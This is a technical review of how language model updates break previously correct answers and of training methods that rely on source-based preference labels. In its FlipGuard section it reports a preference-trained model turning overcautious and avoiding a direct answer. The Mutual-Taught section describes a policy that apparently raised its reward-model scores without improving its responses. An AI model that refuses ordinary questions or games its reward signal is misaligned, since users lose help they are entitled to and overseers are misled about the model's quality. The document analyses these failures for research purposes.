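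The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on which other requests the system is processing. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. Since the changes went in both directions, they would account for an NFR of only about 1% over all questions, far less than the 12.2% for Qwen on MMLU-Pro. Noise can be larger for models that reason at length. Kübler and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy moved by up to 9% between runs that should have been equivalent.

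A better way to separate real changes from noise is to ask each question several times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this for two of the same updates, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to 3. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times with random sampling. For each question, Cacioli then calculated a Reliable Change Index, a statistic that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved:

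$$\text{RCI}(x) = \frac{c_{\text{new}}(x) - c_{\text{old}}(x)}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $c(x)$ is the share of the ten answers that were correct, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the standard error of the difference. Cacioli estimated $S_{\text{diff}}$ by splitting each model's ten answers into two halves and checking how closely their scores agreed. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

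For Qwen, 15.3% of questions reliably improved, 12.7% reliably deteriorated, and 72.0% showed no reliable change. The 12.7% is close to the 12.2% that Sheng and Lu found with one greedy answer per question, although the two studies used different selections of questions. The results for Llama are harder to use because the paper gives 426 changed questions in one place and 591 in another.

The index applies the same standard error to every question, which makes it too lenient for some. For the Llama pair, a change of two answers out of ten counted as reliable. If both models get a question right half the time, chance alone produces a gap that large about 50% of the time. Cacioli presents the method as an approximation and reports that a version with separate standard errors for easier and harder questions found even more change.

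Most of the changes for Qwen were too large for this to matter much. Among the questions that reliably changed, the median shift was nine answers out of ten. If the two models were equally good on a question, a shift that large would happen by chance at most once in about 25,000 tries. This looks much more like the split case, where the new model loses on the same prompts every time, than the uniform case.

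Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that shuffling could produce up to 299 deteriorations for Qwen, more than the 254 observed. Dividing the 560 changed questions between gains and losses by coin flip gives almost exactly the same limit, so the test seems to show only that losses did not outnumber gains, not that the losses were noise.

The losses also clustered by subject. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology, but in law it lost more correct answers than it gained. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, psychology and law but got worse at physics. Someone who used Qwen3 for law would have had a worse model after the update and could not have seen this from the average score.

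For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with single greedy answers. Of the 329 questions whose greedy answer changed between right and wrong, 25% showed no reliable change over ten samples. Conversely, 42% of the reliable changes did not appear in the greedy answers, though the lenient threshold probably inflates that figure. One greedy run therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how many prompts changed, but it is a poor guide to which ones.

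### Testing whether the new model is worse overall

Kübler and colleagues address a different question: given some flips in each direction, has the model become less accurate? Let $b$ be the number of questions that the new model broke and $c$ the number it fixed. If the models are equally accurate, each question on which they disagree is equally likely to be a break or a fix. The chance of seeing at least $b$ breaks is then

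$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(b+c,\ \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge b\big)$$

A small value is evidence that the new model is worse. This is an exact, one-sided form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947, and it uses only the questions on which the models disagree.

Sheng and Lu's results imply that the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 277 correct answers on MMLU-Pro and fixed about 259 wrong ones. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, the probability of at least 277 breaks among these changes would be roughly 0.23, so there is no good evidence that Llama 3.1 is worse at MMLU-Pro overall.

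Comparing the models question by question makes the test much more sensitive than comparing two averages, because their scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together. With accuracy near 50% and flips on 10% of questions, treating the scores as independent would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Kübler and colleagues applied the test to models that developers had compressed or run at lower numerical precision, not to retrained ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it detected an accuracy drop of 0.79 percentage points (p < 0.0001).

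One objection is that flip rates are a poor measure of degradation, since a lower-precision version of one model changed 8.7% of its scores with no loss of accuracy. This is fair if the question is whether to deploy a cheaper copy of a model. But a user whose prompt has stopped working isn't helped when someone else's is fixed. Likewise, in a training loop that labels responses one prompt at a time, a better response to one prompt doesn't make up for a worse response to another.

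Finding the individual prompts that got worse requires sampling both models repeatedly and correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, a 5% threshold would produce up to 100 false alarms on 2,000 unchanged questions. Kübler and colleagues suggest a way to test fewer questions. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro and dropped the questions whose score never changed. The remaining questions, a little over half, contained 86–89% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model later produced.

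### FlipGuard: holding on to the old model where it was better

*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared an SFT model with the same model after a single stage of preference training. In one example, the SFT model answered the question "What are the toughest questions in the world?" with a list, but the preference-trained model had become overcautious and avoided a direct answer.

The two training methods were DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses reinforcement learning to maximise reward minus the KL penalty. Each PPO update makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how far the policy can move in one step.

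FlipGuard adds a check for negative flips during training. With PPO, the check is direct. The old model $\pi_0$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ each answer the prompt, and a flip occurs if the reward model $R$ scores the old response higher by more than a small margin $\epsilon$:

$$R(x, y_{\text{old}}) - R(x, y_{\text{new}}) > \epsilon$$

DPO has no reward model and generates no responses during training, so Zhu and colleagues used the implicit reward instead. They compared the reward of the chosen response $y_w$ under the old model with its reward under the policy. As in the DPO loss, $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

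$$\log \pi_0(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) > \epsilon$$

The check counts a flip when the policy gives the chosen response noticeably less probability than the old model did. This is only a rough stand-in for a real flip because it isn't based on what the policy would write. Plain DPO can lower that probability anyway, so the check may flag many prompts where nothing has gone wrong.

When the check detects a flip, FlipGuard adds a penalty for the KL divergence between the old model and the policy. Reducing that divergence amounts to raising the probability of the old model's responses, so the loss becomes

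$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \gamma\, \mathbf{1}_{\text{flip}}\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary PPO or DPO loss, $\mathbf{1}_{\text{flip}}$ is 1 if there is a flip and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small weight, 0.01 in most experiments. With PPO, $y$ is the old model's better response, so the policy learns to imitate what it used to say. With DPO, $y$ is the chosen response from the dataset, which the old model may never have written. The DPO version is therefore close to the extra term that Pang and colleagues added to their loss, except that it switches on only when the chosen response has lost probability.

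Zhu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on three English datasets: UltraFeedback (general instructions), HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) and a summarisation dataset. They trained ChatGLM3-6B on CVALUES, a Chinese dataset about safety and responsibility. For comparison, they also ran a version that applied the extra term to every prompt. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. The NFR is the share of all test prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the old model's response, the win rate is the share on which it preferred the new model's, and the rest are ties.

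| Dataset and method | Win rate, plain | NFR, plain | NFR, term always on | NFR, FlipGuard | Win rate, FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 56.0% | 24.1% | 21.0% | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 50.0% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 28.3% | 44.1% |
| UltraFeedback, PPO | 32.2% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 24.1% | 36.4% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 35.4% | 39.9% | 32.2% | 31.9% | 45.9% |
| Summarisation, PPO | 18.6% | 38.2% | 32.2% | 23.0% | 26.0% |
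| Summarisation, DPO | 27.2% | 48.2% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 56.8% |
| CVALUES, PPO | 59.7% | 20.1% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 64.9% |
| CVALUES, DPO | 28.7% | 53.6% | 41.9% | 28.0% | 51.4% |

PPO on HH-RLHF is the clearest example of an update that improved responses overall but made many individual ones worse. Out of every 1,000 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new model's response on 560, the old model's on 241, and neither on 199. FlipGuard reduced the new model's losses to 205 and left its wins almost unchanged, so the net effect was fewer losses and more ties.

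In half of the rows, plain training had made the model worse on average, with more losses than wins. FlipGuard's largest improvements are all in those rows, where it cut the NFR by 8 to 26 points. In the four rows where plain training had worked, it cut the NFR by only 2.4 to 4.0 points. Much of the headline gain therefore came from correcting failed training runs, which makes it less impressive as a remedy for negative flips. The reductions were also modest for three other 7B starting models, at 0.2 to 3.8 points with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

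Keeping the new model close to the old one can also reduce wins. With DPO on HH-RLHF, FlipGuard removed 39 losses but also 59 wins per 1,000 prompts. Checking which prompts need the extra term still seems worthwhile, because applying it to every prompt increased the negative flip rate (NFR) in three of the eight rows, while FlipGuard reduced it in all eight.

How an update scores depends heavily on the judge. For plain DPO on summarisation, the new model had 27.2% wins and 48.2% losses when judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but it won more often than it lost when judged by Llama 3 70B (51.5% wins, 32.3% losses) or a reward model (57.4% wins, 39.8% losses).

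On GSM8K, where accuracy doesn't depend on a judge, the SFT model scored 39.9%, and DPO on UltraFeedback reduced this to 5.5%. The score was 24.7% with FlipGuard and 24.0% with its term always on. Most of the recovery evidently came from raising the probability of chosen responses, and very little from checking for flips first. Even with FlipGuard, the model lost more than a third of its original accuracy.

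### MUSCLE: training an adapter for compatibility

Echterhoff and colleagues worked on updates to the base model. Many developers adapt a base model to a task such as summarisation by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, while the base stays fixed. When a new base model comes out, they have to train a new adapter, and the resulting model can fail on prompts the old one handled well.

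MUSCLE trains the new adapter further on the same task data. At each token, it checks whether the model's top prediction is correct. If it is, training pulls the model towards the new task model's predictions. Otherwise, training pulls it towards the old task model's predictions. Writing $m_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction at token $i$ and $m_i = 0$ for a correct one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ m_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)_i + (1-m_i)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)_i \Big]$$

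The method needs the old model only during training, so the developer doesn't have to keep it in service. These results are typical, with the NFR over all test questions:

| Task | Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Accuracy with MUSCLE | NFR, plain | NFR, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence ending) | Llama 1 → 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| HellaSwag | Phi 1.5 → 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
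| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | Llama 1 → 2 | 74.9% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| GSM8K | Phi 1.5 → 2 | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | Phi 1 → 1.5 | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The largest reduction in flips was 40%, for Llama on HellaSwag. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 percentage points, and a model that makes fewer mistakes will get fewer previously correct answers wrong. If flips had fallen only in proportion to the error rate, the negative flip rate (NFR) would have dropped from 10.3% to about 7.8%. It dropped to 6.1%, so the rise in accuracy could explain about 60% of the reduction. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both models, much as an ensemble does.

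MUSCLE worked best when the two models were about equally accurate. It had little effect when the new model was much more accurate, and it slightly increased flips in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on HellaSwag. This makes sense because a much weaker model provides little useful guidance. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, and training its successor to behave more like it reduced accuracy by 3 points without preventing flips.

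The paper also counts cases in which both models are wrong but give different wrong answers. It argues that people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes, so replacing an old mistake with a new one is also a problem for them. A standard NFR excludes these changes.

FlipGuard and MUSCLE both appeared two years before Cacioli's repeated-sampling results. It would be useful to know how many of the flips they prevented were lasting regressions and how many were unlucky single responses.

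### Sending risky prompts back to the old model

A developer could also leave the new model unchanged and keep the old one running for prompts that the new model is likely to get wrong. This requires a way to identify those prompts without knowing the right answers.

Sheng and Lu tested several signals. The simplest is the new model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two models. For example, *likelihood drift* measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-flip. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

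No signal was best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, confidence was hard to beat, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly. On MATH, adding likelihood drift raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference for the other two. Adding it also helped in most cases for programs, though HumanEval had only 10 to 17 flips per update. Combining several of the comparison signals rarely did better than using the best one alone.

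Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the pattern depends on what makes an answer correct. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, and the model's confidence reflects that decision well. A program can be fluent and highly probable from start to finish and still fail because of one line. Flips are also not confined to prompts that the old model found difficult. The old model's confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of at least 0.74, but was close to guessing for most updates on HumanEval.

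The difference between the old and new models' answer probabilities is of little use for detecting which answers an update made worse. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had right, it had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, but any different answer to those questions is wrong, so the signal only detects that the answer changed. In real use, the developer doesn't know which old answers were right. On the full set of MMLU-Pro questions, the signal's AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, and the AUROC of confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence presumably also picks out questions that neither model can answer.

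For a trial of selective fallback, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of prompts to the old model. Accuracy rises only if this repairs more negative flips than it undoes improvements. They reported three cases:

- For Qwen2 to 2.5 on GSM8K, a comparison signal caught 12 of 45 flips, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points because the old model got about 16 other questions wrong. Confidence caught 18 flips.
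- For Llama 3 to 3.1 on MBPP, likelihood drift caught 8 of 26 flips, twice as many as confidence, and accuracy did not change.
- For Gemma 1.1 to 2 on HumanEval, a comparison signal caught 5 of 17 flips and confidence caught none. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems.

Only the Gemma case is a clear gain, and it rests on very few problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance. Fallback also takes a lot of extra compute, because the comparison signals require the old model to process every prompt, including the 90% that the new model answers.

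## What goes wrong when the newer model's response is assumed to be better?

A developer who cannot tell which prompts an update made worse can still build preference pairs with source-based labels, which mark the response from whichever source is better on average as preferred. These labels take almost no effort to produce. SPIN, Self-Sampling Preference Optimization and Mutual-Taught all start from such labels, but they differ in which source they treat as better and how they check that assumption.

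### SPIN: the dataset's answer always wins

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which needs only the prompts and answers that the developer already has from SFT. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the SFT dataset.
2. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen response and the model's answer becomes the rejected one.
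3. Training on these pairs produces the next model. The loss is the DPO loss, with the current model as both the starting point and the reference model.

The paper describes the dataset's answers as human-written, but in the experiments they came from UltraChat200k, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. The labels therefore ranked one model's answers above another's, and the higher-ranked model was probably much stronger.

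SPIN has no check on individual pairs. If the model writes a better answer than the dataset contains, that answer still becomes the rejected one. What SPIN does have is a natural stopping point. If training solves each round exactly, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. A response tends to gain probability if it is more common in the dataset than in the model's own output, and to lose probability if it is less common. Once the two distributions match, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model stops changing. The quality of a response appears nowhere in the formula. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset puts a ceiling on performance. By the same formula, a model that had overtaken the dataset on some prompts would lose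 that advantage.

The starting model was a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and the pairs came from 50,000 prompts. Over four rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and then 63.2. By comparison, another pass of SFT on the full dataset lowered the score to 57.2, and DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 reached 61.3. Crude labels can evidently work well when one source is clearly better than the other. Most of the gain came from GSM8K (26.8% to 39.0%) and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods (43.7% to 54.9%). Scores on two of the six benchmarks fell slightly.

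The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. The researchers deliberately caused part of this slowdown by cutting the learning rate for the last two rounds and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. Several later methods, including Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization, triplet self-play and SPACE, are designed to keep this kind of training from stalling or becoming unstable.

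The average score rose by 0.85 points between the second and third rounds, but not every answer improved. One prompt in the paper asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with growth nearby. The dataset's answer is that the model has no access to current figures. The second-round model gave no growth figures, but the third-round model quoted precise forecasts and attributed them to a PwC report. Chen and colleagues had flagged this kind of detail as a possible hallucination when the starting model gave percentages for commuters in Southampton.

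### Self-Sampling Preference Optimization: a test before the label

Self-Sampling Preference Optimization applies a similar idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing random noise in steps. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) presented the first version in *SEPPO* as Semi-Policy Preference Optimization. Each training example has a prompt and one image known to be good. An earlier checkpoint of the model, a copy saved during training, generates a second image for the same prompt.

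SPIN would mark the second image as rejected. Zhang and colleagues found that older checkpoints are not always worse, so they test each case first. The test uses the good image $y_w$ as an anchor and compares its probability under the current model $\pi_\theta$ and the earlier checkpoint $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$s = \operatorname{sign}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

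If $s$ is positive, the current model is closer to the good image than the checkpoint was, so the checkpoint's image counts as a loser. If $s$ is negative, the checkpoint was closer, so its image counts as a winner and training raises the probability of both images.

This test seems to help. The trained model scored 21.57 with it and 20.88 without it on PickScore, a learned measure of how much people would like an image. It is unclear how often the test turned a loser into a winner, because the paper's discussion of that rate contradicts its definition of the sign.

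The test is still indirect, because it doesn't use the image the checkpoint generated. A checkpoint might give the anchor a low probability and still produce a different image that is just as good. FlipGuard's check for DPO compares the same two probabilities and has the same weakness. Both methods also need a trustworthy response to every prompt, which the developer doesn't have in a loop where models write all the responses.

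### Mutual-Taught: before and after an update

In both of those methods, outside data supplies the better response. Mutual-Taught relies directly on the assumption that the newer model is better. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, designed it to keep a reward model accurate as the policy's responses drift away from those that the reward model learned from. It trains the two in turn:

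1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The shortest response with an above-average score becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs updates the policy.
2. The policies from before and after the update each answer a separate set of prompts. The newer policy's response becomes the chosen one.
3. The reward model trains on these before-and-after pairs, mixed with pairs from the first step. It then scores responses for the next policy update.

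Two checks guard against bad labels, one on the whole policy and one on individual pairs. First, the researchers compare several checkpoints from each update with the previous policy on 2,000 prompts and keep the one with the highest win rate. If that checkpoint wins less than 60% of the time, they discard the update and stop. Second, they remove any pair in which the older response scores higher than the newer one by at least one standard deviation of the older responses' scores.

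Both checks rely on the old reward model, whose mistakes the new pairs are supposed to correct. The filter also keeps many labels that contradict the reward model's own scores. Suppose the newer policy wins exactly 60% of comparisons, and the two policies' scores follow bell curves with the same spread and are uncorrelated across prompts. The filter would then remove about 17% of pairs, but 28% of the remaining labels would still contradict the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, 33% of them would.

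Shi and colleagues deliberately keep pairs in which the reward model prefers the older response. The reward model learns little from labels that match its own ranking, so any new information has to come from the disagreements. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only when the reward model is wrong about the pair. If the newer response is actually worse, training on the pair teaches the reward model the wrong preference.

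The researchers tested two alternatives. One kept only the pairs in which the reward model scored the newer response clearly higher, and the other ignored which model wrote each response and labelled every pair by the reward model's scores. Compared with the standard filter, these alternatives scored 0.5 to 0.7 points lower on AlpacaEval-2, a later version of the instruction benchmark AlpacaEval, and 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on RewardBench, which tests reward models. These differences are too small to show that source-based labels added much to the information already in the reward model's scores.

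The policy started from Llama 3 8B, and two updates raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval-2 from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of iterative DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more data to train the policy. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0. On GSM8K, however, the policy's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 70.7%, so some prompts it used to answer correctly must have become negative flips.

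In a longer experiment, Shi and colleagues split the same policy-training prompts into four smaller batches and ran four updates:

| Update | Win rate over the previous policy (reward model as judge) | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The reward model scored the fourth policy's response above the third's on 57.7% of prompts, but the fourth policy's AlpacaEval-2 score was 4.6 points lower. AlpacaEval-2 compares each policy with a fixed GPT-4 model, so the fourth policy could in principle still beat the third head to head. More likely, the policy had learned to get higher reward scores without giving better responses. Marking its responses as chosen would then have been wrong on average as well as on individual prompts.

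The 60% floor caught this case, but a 55% floor would have missed it. Shi and colleagues set the floor with the first update's 63.5% in mind, and one run is not enough to tell whether the same floor would suit another model. Their proof that every round improves on the last offers no extra protection, because it assumes the source-based labels are unbiased.

### What 400 wrong labels teach

Suppose the newer model's response is better on 600 of 1,000 prompts and there are no ties. Marking it as chosen every time produces 400 wrong labels. Shi and colleagues expect win rates to drift towards 50% as training goes on, so the share of wrong labels grows just as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

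As with the uniform and split cases earlier, the number of wrong labels matters less than where they fall. To work out what a model learns from them, suppose the chosen response always comes from source $A$ and the rejected one always comes from source $B$. Take two texts, $y$ and $y'$, that either source could write. Among the pairs that contain both, the share in which $y$ is the chosen one is

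$$\frac{A(y)\,B(y')}{A(y)\,B(y') + A(y')\,B(y)}$$

DPO and ordinary reward models both fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares. With enough data, the reward they learn is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{A(y)}{B(y)}$$

plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. This reward measures how typical a response is of one source compared with the other. The exact solution for SPIN is a special case, with the dataset as $A$ and the previous model as $B$.

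Sometimes this is just what the developer wants. In the earlier example of the two bell curves, if quality is the only difference between the models' responses and the newer model's mean is $d$ standard deviations higher, then $\log(A/B)$ equals $d$ times the quality of the response, plus a constant. So the learned reward ranks every response correctly, even if 40% of the individual labels are wrong. Most of the errors fall on pairs of similar quality, and over many pairs the correct labels outweigh them.

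Now take a prompt that the update made worse. Suppose it has one right answer and one wrong answer. The older model gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the newer model gives it 50% of the time. If the developer samples one response from each, there are three possible outcomes:

- Both models give the same answer in 50% of pairs, which teach nothing.
- The newer model is wrong and the older one is right in 35% of pairs, so the label is wrong.
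- The newer model is right and the older one is wrong in 15% of pairs, so the label is correct.

Of the informative pairs, 70% have the wrong label, so collecting more does not help. If the developer trains the newer model on these pairs with $\beta = 1$ and solves the round exactly, its chance of giving the right answer falls from 50% to 30%. On a prompt where the last update had raised the chance from 50% to 70%, the same procedure would raise it to 84%. Training on source-based labels continues whatever change the last update made, whether good or bad.

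In the split case, every pair from a losing prompt pushes the policy away from the better answer. Cacioli's repeated samples from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 suggest that real updates come close to this on some prompts.

These figures indicate the direction of the effect better than its size. Real training uses a smaller $\beta$, which would make the exact solution more extreme, but it stops long before reaching that solution. Prompts also share network weights, so what the model learns from the 600 correctly labelled prompts can carry over to the other 400. If the newer model's responses are clearer on almost every prompt, the policy may learn to write more clearly and improve even on prompts with wrong labels. The Delta Learning Hypothesis similarly holds that a model can learn from the difference between two weak responses.

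Sharing helps less when the losses have something in common, such as their subject. Qwen3 lost more correct answers on law questions than it gained. If a developer marked its responses as chosen on those questions, most of the labels would favor the wrong answer wherever only one of the two models was right. The correct labels about law would be too few to outweigh them.

A trait unrelated to quality can also spread through shared weights. The average length of Mutual-Taught's responses on AlpacaEval-2 grew by 15% from the starting policy to the final one, even though the rule favoured short chosen responses. A reward model trained on before-and-after pairs can learn to favour whatever the newer policy does more often, including writing longer responses.

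### A correction for random flips

If wrong labels were random, a developer could correct for them. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each true label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, independently of everything else, and that $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Let $\ell(a,b)$ be the DPO loss when $a$ is the chosen response and $b$ the rejected one. Their corrected loss for a recorded pair is

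$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss is a multiple of the loss for the recorded label minus a smaller multiple of the loss for the opposite label. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it is $3\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - 2\,\ell(y_l, y_w)$.

To see how this works, take five copies of a pair in which $a$ is truly better than $b$. On average, three have the correct label and two have the reversed one. Their total loss is

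$$3\,\big[3\,\ell(a,b) - 2\,\ell(b,a)\big] + 2\,\big[3\,\ell(b,a) - 2\,\ell(a,b)\big] = 5\,\ell(a,b)$$

which is exactly the loss for five correct labels. The errors cancel on average, whatever the policy's current weights.

The correction also makes a pair's weight in training depend less on whether the policy agrees with its label. Under plain DPO, a pair that contradicts the policy by a margin of 2 has about seven times the weight of a pair that agrees with it by the same margin. With the corrected loss at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it has only about 1.4 times the weight, so a reversed label can no longer dominate training simply because the policy disagrees with it.

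The cost is a need for more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that the error in the trained policy is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping the same guarantee therefore takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as clean labels would. If $\varepsilon$ were the share of comparisons that the newer model loses, the bill would rise quickly:

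| Win rate of the newer model | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Error bound, relative to clean labels | Pairs needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 60% | 400 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 55% | 450 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 51% | 490 | 50 times | 2,500 times |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They artificially reversed some labels and found that the corrected loss was more robust to heavy noise than plain DPO. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumption about label noise holds, but labels based on which model wrote the response violate that assumption.

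Suppose the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to the overall error rate, but the true error rate on a given prompt is $e(x)$. If $a$ is the better response to that prompt, the expected corrected loss is

$$\frac{\big(1 - \varepsilon - e(x)\big)\,\ell(a,b) + \big(e(x) - \varepsilon\big)\,\ell(b,a)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

When $e(x) = \varepsilon$, this reduces to $\ell(a,b)$, as intended. But in the split case, where the newer model always wins on 600 prompts and always loses on 400, no prompt has an error rate of 0.4. On the 400 prompts where it loses, $e(x) = 1$ and the expected loss is $3\,\ell(b,a) - 2\,\ell(a,b)$, so minimising it teaches the policy to prefer the worse response.

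On those prompts, the corrected loss can do more damage than plain DPO. Under plain DPO, a pair's weight falls towards zero once the policy has adopted its label. The corrected loss keeps strengthening the preference because it relies on opposite labels to counteract this, and these prompts have none. An older remedy, conservative DPO, would be safer here. It averages the losses for the recorded label and its reverse, with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues criticise it as biased, and it would still teach the wrong preference on the 400 prompts. But with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, its optimum is only a 60% preference for the recorded winner, which limits the harm.

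Tuning $\varepsilon$ would not solve the problem. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means testing several values on data held out from training. If the held-out pairs are also labelled by source, they contain the same errors on the same kinds of prompt. Even if the held-out labels were correct, a single value of $\varepsilon$ could not describe an error rate of 0 on some prompts and 1 on others.

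### Noise that depends on the prompt

More recent work does allow the error rate to vary. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give each prompt and pair of responses, written together as $z$, its own error rates. Let $\eta(z)$ be the probability that the first response is truly preferred, $\varepsilon_0(z)$ the chance of reversing a label that favours the first response, and $\varepsilon_1(z)$ the chance of reversing one that favours the second. The probability that the recorded label favours the first response is then

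$$q(z) = \big(1-\varepsilon_0(z)\big)\,\eta(z) + \varepsilon_1(z)\,\big(1-\eta(z)\big)$$

With clean labels, the ideal gap between the two responses' implicit rewards in DPO is $\log\frac{\eta(z)}{1-\eta(z)}$, where $\eta(z)$ is the probability that people prefer the first response. With noisy labels, DPO instead learns $\log\frac{q(z)}{1-q(z)}$, where $q(z)$ is the probability that the recorded label favours the first response. If $\eta(z)$ is 0.7 but $q(z)$ is 0.3, the learned gap is −0.85 when it should be +0.85.

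Source-based labels are an extreme case. If the first response is the newer model's, the developer never reverses a label that favours it, so $\varepsilon_0 = 0$, and always reverses one that favours the other response, so $\varepsilon_1 = 1$. The formula then gives $q(z) = 1$ for every value of $\eta(z)$. Once the developer knows which model wrote which text, the label on a single pair adds no information about which text is better.

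Qu and colleagues try to undo the shift by weighting each pair. They prove that suitable weights would recover the clean solution under ideal conditions, and they train a small network to find them. Earlier methods of this kind usually needed some reliable labels to guide the network. Qu and colleagues instead translate each prompt from English into Chinese and back, and train the network to favour weights that keep the policy's preference between the two responses the same. This makes sense for catching random errors, since a preference that changes with the wording of the prompt is probably not well founded.

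This check is much weaker on source-based labels, because a policy that has learned to prefer the newer model's mistakes can prefer them just as consistently after the translation. The proof also assumes that $q(z)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that both labels are possible for each pair. If a pair only ever has the wrong label, a positive weight can reduce the pair's influence but cannot reverse its label. The experiments don't test this case either, because they reversed labels at random.

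Qu and colleagues review other recent remedies. Some smooth the labels, some prepare for a worst-case mix of data, and some filter out pairs that look unreliable. Many of these methods rely on a fixed form of noise or a rule of thumb for spotting bad labels. Others learn a weight for each pair from how training unfolds, but they usually need a validation set with fairly reliable labels.

Developers who use source-based labels still need to compare at least some of the responses to get reliable information. They could judge a sample of pairs in each subject before trusting the newer model there. With 100 comparisons in a subject, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 percentage points. That sample is large enough to show that the newer model wins only 35% of law questions, but far too small to identify the individual questions on which it got worse.

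## Why can pairs labelled by model, not by response, still improve training?

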